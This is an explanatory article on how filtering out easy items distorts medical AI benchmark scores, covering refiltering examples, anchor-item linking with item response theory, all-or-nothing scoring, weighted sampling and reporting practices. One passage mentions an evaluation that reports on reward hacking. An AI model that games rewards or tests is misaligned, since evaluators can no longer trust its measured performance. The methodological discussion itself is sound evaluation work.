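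The human reference score of 42.6% comes from students and trainees who answered the original questions, before the rewording and the extra options, so it isn't quite comparable with model scores on the new questions either. Zuo and colleagues expect these changes to have a minimal effect on people because the clinical content is the same, but they didn't test this. More plausible wrong options would normally make a question harder, so a model that scores above 42.6% on the new questions has probably outperformed the students and trainees by more than the difference in scores.

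### When the set is filtered again

Suppose a builder has a pool of 1,000 questions and wants to keep the benchmark hard as models improve. Model M is released in 2025 and never changes, and Model N is released in 2026.

| Difficulty | Questions | M answers correctly | N answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 95% | 98% |
| Moderate | 300 | 70% | 90% |
| Hard | 200 | 40% | 65% |
| Very hard | 100 | 15% | 30% |

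The 2025 filter removes the easy questions. In 2026, the builder filters again with newer models, which removes the moderate questions as well.

| Set | Questions | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 68.5% | 82.2% |
| 2025 version | 600 | 50.8% | 71.7% |
| 2026 version | 300 | 31.7% | 53.3% |

M scores 19 points lower on the new version than on the old one, although the model is the same. If a developer compares M's published 50.8% from 2025 with N's 53.3% on the new version, a year of progress looks like 2.5 points, even though N leads M by more than 20 points on either version.

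A fixed retention threshold can make scores almost independent of progress. If MedicalAgentsBench applied its rule every year with a new panel of models, the panel's average score on the answers used for filtering would never exceed 40%, even if models had learned to answer most of the questions in the original pool.

Different filters can also put two parts of one benchmark on different scales. On MedXpertQA, o1 scored 56.3% on a sample of the image questions, almost 12 points higher than on the text questions. Zuo and colleagues warn that the two scores can't be compared, because they filtered the text questions more strictly and gave them twice as many answer options.

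### Anchor items and a common scale

Anchor items are items that a builder keeps unchanged in every version so that scores can be compared. The simplest method is to compare models on the anchors alone, but with 100 anchors each model's score has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. Item response theory uses the anchors to put all the other items on the same scale too. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly:

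P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination parameter, a, determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. A model one unit above the item's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time if a is 1 and 88% of the time if a is 2.

The formula depends only on a(θ − b), so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities the same. Software usually fixes the scale by giving the tested models' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Fitting the 2025 and 2026 results separately therefore produces two different scales. If the 2026 models are better on average, an unchanged item will appear easier on the 2026 scale.

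Take three anchor items with these estimated difficulties:

| Anchor item | 2025 scale | 2026 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Linking the scales means finding A and B such that the 2025 value equals A times the 2026 value plus B. A is the ratio of the spreads, and the difficulties span 2.4 units on the 2025 scale and 2.0 on the 2026 scale, so A is 1.2. (With more anchors, the usual choice is the ratio of the standard deviations, which is also 1.2 here.) B makes the averages match, so it is 0.2 − 1.2 × (−0.8) = 1.16.

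If an older model has an ability of 0.5 on the 2025 scale and a newer one has 0.5 on the 2026 scale, the newer model is stronger, because its ability on the 2025 scale is 1.2 × 0.5 + 1.16 = 1.76. If the second anchor has a discrimination of 1 on the 2025 scale, the older model has a 57% chance of answering it correctly and the newer one has an 83% chance. The same conversion works for every other item in the 2026 version, including those the older model was never tested on.

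The two-parameter model needs some changes for medical benchmarks. It assumes that a very weak AI system almost always fails, which isn't true of multiple-choice questions. A third parameter can account for guessing by setting a minimum probability of a correct answer, which matters most on filtered sets because many scores are close to that minimum. Rubric scores need a version of the model that allows partial credit. Treating each criterion as a separate item would violate the assumption that results on different items are independent at a given ability level, because one misunderstanding can make an answer fail several criteria.

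### Where linking fails

Anchor items have to be exempt from the difficulty filter. If the builder discards everything the newer models answer correctly, the easy and moderate anchors disappear first, and older models fail nearly all of the very hard ones that remain. When a model fails every anchor, the data show that its ability is low but not how low. They also can't show how difficult an item is if every model fails it.

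Even if the models solve some of the remaining anchors, the link is unstable if the anchors' difficulties span a narrow range. Suppose three hard anchors have difficulties of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 on the 2025 scale, and their true values on the 2026 scale are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Then A and B are both 1, and a model at −1 on the 2026 scale belongs at 0 on the 2025 scale. If the builder estimates the third anchor at 1.3 instead of 1.2, A falls to about 0.65 and the same model lands at 0.7, a shift seven times the size of the error. If the anchors had ranged from −1 to 2, the same error would have had little effect.

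Linking also assumes that an anchor is equally hard for all models of the same ability. Filtering can break this assumption when one model line supplies most of the panel, as Qwen did for *MedRECT*, because it then disproportionately keeps items that this line gets wrong. For example, such anchors might have an average difficulty of 1.5 for Qwen models and 1.0 for equally able models from other lines. If the builder tests mostly Qwen models in 2025 and mostly others in 2026, the anchors will appear half a unit easier in 2026. The link will then add half a unit to every 2026 model's estimated ability, falsely showing progress and raising a 50% predicted chance of answering a typical item correctly to 62%.

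A benchmark builder can look for anchor questions biased against one model line by estimating each anchor's difficulty separately for each line and dropping those whose estimates differ between lines. But if the filter has biased nearly all the anchors against the same line, none will stand out from the rest. Anchors that were in newer models' training data cause a similar error, because they become easier for those models for reasons other than medical ability.

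## Keeping a benchmark hard without discarding what models do well

A builder can make a benchmark harder, and leave more room for scores to improve, without removing any cases. The scoring can require more of each answer, or the format can give the model less help. If the benchmark has to be small, the builder can select mostly hard cases while still giving easy ones a chance of being included.

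### Stricter scoring on every item

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. A language model plays the patient. The tested model has 32 turns to question the patient, order tests and take other actions through software tools, and record a diagnosis. It passes only if it makes the right diagnosis, uses every required tool, keeps its actions within the case's constraints, and asks about every topic on the clinician's list. The median case requires five tools and four topics.

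Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly but passed only 29.4%, the highest pass rate of the 31 models. On average it asked about 89.9% of the required topics, but it used all the required tools in only 44.1% of cases. The 31 models averaged 73.6% for diagnosis and 13.4% for passing. A filter that discarded every case Claude diagnosed correctly would have left 31 of the 333. Strict scoring keeps all 333, and the best model still fails about 70% of them. It also ranks some models differently than diagnosis alone would. GPT-5.6 Terra made more correct diagnoses than GPT-5.4 (84.7% against 80.2%) but passed fewer cases (8.4% against 23.4%).

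Some of the difficulty comes from having to meet every requirement in a case. A model that meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time, independently, meets all ten only 35% of the time, so a low pass rate can come from many small omissions. Faults in the requirements add up in the same way. If each of ten requirements has a 3% chance of being wrong or impossible to meet, about 26% of the cases will be impossible to pass. Fang and colleagues collected successful runs by 27 model configurations on 283 of the cases, but only 187 had a successful run. The other 96 may be very hard, or some may have a faulty requirement, and physicians would have to check which.

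The checks are fairly crude. The scoring program checks that each required tool's exact name appears in the record, whether or not the tool returned anything useful. One small model passed a case even though its later messages to the patient were garbled. Results also vary a lot from run to run. On a subset of 50 cases, Grok 4.7 passed 22% with the default limit on steps, 50% with 45 steps, 38% with 60 and 30% with no limit. Allowing more steps probably helped, but it can't explain the fall after 45. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-5.4-mini as the simulated patient, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 took the lead from GPT-6 Astra.

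Each model attempted each case once, and repeated attempts would reduce this noise. CHI-Bench is another all-or-nothing clinical benchmark, and *InclusionMed* runs each of its cases three times and counts one success in three as a third of a point. A benchmark builder can also give partial credit above a minimum, as *ClinConsensus* does with its physician-based pass mark.

### Harder formats

Nananukul and Kejriwal made their exam questions harder by hiding the answer options. Twelve models wrote free-text answers to 2,576 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer matched the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options shown to 50.9% without them. Every model lost 24 to 40 points, and the two medically trained MedGemma models lost the most. The average gap between a developer's larger and smaller model grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so hiding the options also separated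 these models better.

Lucky guesses account for little of the 31-point drop. If a model that scores 82.3% either knows the answer or picks at random among four options, it knows 76.4% of the answers, so guessing accounts for only about 6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to rule out wrong options or recognise the right one.

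But some exam questions make no sense without their options. One begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and many true statements would complete it. Other questions have several defensible free-text answers, but the key lists only one. The judge seems to have applied the keys accurately. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one, and a veterinarian who reviewed 50 verdicts agreed with 49. But it can't correct a wrong key. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keys that accept alternative answers, and benchmark builders would also need to rewrite or drop questions that depend on their options. The free-text format doesn't help against contamination either, since models' advantage on familiar questions roughly doubled.

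Adding wrong options, as Zuo and colleagues did for MedXpertQA, is a milder change. It lowers the chance of guessing correctly, but a model that recognises the right answer will still score the same unless a new option misleads it.

Turning a written case into a conversation can change the results far more. Fang and colleagues compared how well models diagnosed from a complete intake summary and in the simulated consultation. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 63.9% on the summaries to 29.4% in the consultation, while GPT-5.4 rose from 67.3% to 80.2%, perhaps because it could order tests, so the gap between them grew from 3 points to 51. A new format therefore measures a partly different skill, and the benchmark's builder has to argue that doctors need that skill. This argument is easy to make for questioning a patient but harder for remembering the exact name of a software tool.

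### Sampling instead of discarding

When money or graders' time limits the number of items, a builder can draw a sample in which hard items are more likely to appear. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend probability samples for AI evaluation, which means that every item in the pool has a known chance of selection above zero. To estimate a model's score on the whole pool, the builder divides its score on each sampled item by that item's chance of selection:

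estimated pool score = (1/N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the number of items in the pool, yᵢ is the model's score on item i, πᵢ is the item's chance of selection, and the sum runs over the sampled items. An item with a one-in-eight chance of selection counts eight times if it is drawn and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. This formula is called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

The table uses the 3,076 questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used as an example. It shows what a sample would contain on average if the builder took an eighth of the questions that all twelve models solved, a third of those that only some solved, and all of those that none solved.

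| Solved by | Questions in pool | Chance of selection | Sampled | Qwen 3.7 Plus correct | Llama 3.1 8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all twelve models | 1,448 | 1/8 | 181 | 181 | 181 |
| some models | 1,521 | 1/3 | 507 | 423 | 186 |
| no model | 107 | 1 | 107 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,076 | | 795 | 604 (76.0%) | 367 (46.2%) |

Without weights, Qwen scores 76.0%. With them, it has 8 × 181 + 3 × 423 = 2,717 correct answers out of 3,076, or 88.3%, which is its actual score on the pool. The same calculation gives Llama 2,006 correct answers, or 65.2%, which also matches its actual score. A particular sample would differ slightly from these scores, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points for Qwen using a quarter of the questions.

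If the builder instead filters out the 1,448 easy questions, their chance of selection is zero. The formula then divides by zero, and no other weights can recover the pool score. Imagine two new models that both match Qwen on the remaining 1,628 questions. One answers all the easy questions correctly and the other only 90% of them, so their pool scores are 88.3% and 83.6%. Any weighting of the 1,628 questions gives both models the same estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of them. The sample above would reflect the difference, because the weaker model would miss about 18 of the 181 easy questions and each miss would count eight times.

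Weighting also removes the own-vote penalty on average, even if the builder scores the same answers that served as the panel's votes. The votes affect only an item's chance of selection, and the weights correct for that. The unweighted score still includes the penalty.

Using a larger sample does not correct the error caused by leaving out the weights. Kawano and colleagues took conversations that users had rated for satisfaction and sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. They then calculated the average as if the sample were random. The error persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. An unweighted benchmark of 10,000 mostly hard cases would have the same problem as one of 500 if readers took its score to describe ordinary cases.

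Past results can make a weighted estimate more precise. Kawano and colleagues start with a prediction for every item in the pool, such as the share of earlier models that solved it. They average these predictions and add the weighted average of the prediction errors in the sample. Good predictions leave only small errors to estimate, and the correction removes any systematic error in poor ones. The builder therefore needs to keep the panel's results for unsampled items too.

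*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses a related shortcut, in which each selected question represents a group of similar difficulty and is given that group's weight. Unless the selection is random, this depends on each chosen question behaving like the rest of its group. Kawano and colleagues cite a study in which no method of choosing such subsets consistently beat random selection when the tested model was more accurate than the models used to build the method. This is usually the case for new frontier models.

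Sampling too few easy questions makes the estimated score unstable. If each had a one in a hundred chance of being included, a single miss would lower the estimate by more than three points. The weighted score also returns to 88%, so only the separate score for the hard group leaves room to measure improvement, and that group still contains the questions with wrong answer keys. The sampled easy questions can at least serve as anchor items in later versions.

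Shao and colleagues built MedicalAgentsBench by keeping 862 hard questions out of about 10,200. A weighted sample of the same size, still rich in hard questions, would have cost about the same to run and also let researchers estimate each system's score on the full datasets.

### Selecting with some models and scoring others

A builder who wants a hard set can use one group of models to select the items and score a different group on them. Zheng and Yang (2026) show how this works on five general benchmarks in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* They split the models into two halves by owner, meaning the account or organisation that released them. They used one half to select items and scored the other half on those items, then swapped the halves, so no owner's models influenced the items used to score them.

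They wanted to find the items on which model families of equal ability perform most alike, so they didn't select for difficulty. Within each subject, they divided the items into up to four levels of difficulty and kept half the items at each level. They counted each remaining item twice, so the mix of subjects and difficulty stayed the same.

The overall ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. On four of the benchmarks, however, 31 to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other changed places, compared with 11 to 25% under random selections of the same length and mix. On the fifth benchmark, the two rates were about equal. Close comparisons therefore still depend on how the builder chose the items, even when a model's own answers are kept out of the selection. The top four models on MedQA-USMLE, for example,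 are within one point of each other.

The method works less well for medical benchmarks because their panels often have only three to ten models. Half of such a panel gives only a rough measure of difficulty, and models in different halves answer different items, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Selecting items with an unrelated, weaker model avoids the split but may not produce a set that is hard for strong models, as happened with *MedPRMBench*.

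An easier option is to have the panel models answer the retained items again and report only the new answers. Judging by Li's measurements, this removes most, but not all, of the own-vote penalty.

Fresh answers also matter when researchers compare different ways of using one model. On the questions in MedicalAgentsBench, o3-mini averaged 27.8% when it simply answered, 32.7% when prompted to reason step by step, and 35.1% when used with MDAgents, a framework for group discussion. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the added reasoning. But o3-mini was also one of the models used to filter the questions. If its plain answers were the ones used, the filter favoured questions those answers got wrong. That would lower the 27.8% but affect the other two scores much less, so almost any change of method would look like an improvement. *MedCoG* (2026), which introduces a later reasoning method,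 reuses these hard questions but also tests on all 1,273 MedQA questions, which it describes as more representative. A gain that also appears on the full set can't come from the filter alone.

### Larger and more varied panels

Adding models to a panel reduces the weight of each vote, but Li found that it doesn't remove the effect of related models. A larger random panel tends to include more models from the same line, so their shared weaknesses still affect which items stay.

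Limiting the number of panel models from each line deals with this more directly. Li's more varied panels put a line's non-voting models at less of a disadvantage, but he didn't test whether the resulting rankings were better. Related models can also be hard to identify, because developers build many medical models on Llama or Qwen and give them new names. However varied the panel is, a filter still discards routine cases and keeps questions with wrong answer keys.

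### What builders should publish

Besides the panel, the rule and the item-level results that Li asks builders to report, readers need the number of discarded items and scores on both the full pool and the hard part. Four medical benchmarks compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Panel named | Rule | Number discarded | Scores reported on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA (Zuo and colleagues) | yes | incomplete | at every step | retained questions only |
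| MedicalAgentsBench (Shao and colleagues) | yes | clear | overall | full datasets and hard part |
| Five clinical cases (Ismail and colleagues) | yes | clear | not given | retained cases only |
| *MedPRMBench* | yes (one model) | clear | overall | full test and hard subset |

The rules for MedicalAgentsBench and the five clinical cases settle ties, but MedXpertQA's rule doesn't cover questions that a small model answers correctly on only some attempts.

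Publishing both sets of scores is the most useful of these practices because readers can work out how models do on the discarded items. The reversal between o3-mini and QwQ-32B on the MMLU-Pro health questions was found this way. Bazoge's release of the questions removed from MediQAl is even better because anyone can test new models on them.

Ismail and colleagues print each model's score on each of their five cases, so readers can try other cut-offs. They also follow OpenAI's guidance for third-party evaluations and report on contamination, refusals, reward hacking and other topics. None of these topics covers case selection, so readers have to notice for themselves that the three models being compared were also used to select the cases.

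The papers on the three larger benchmarks give only totals for the panel's answers. A file with one row per item and one column per model would let readers recalculate the effect of any filter. Nananukul and Kejriwal released their models' output for every question, although they didn't filter anything, and Fang and colleagues released all 333 cases with 13,962 recorded runs. A benchmark builder who wants to keep the questions private could publish a file of per-item results with item numbers in place of the text.
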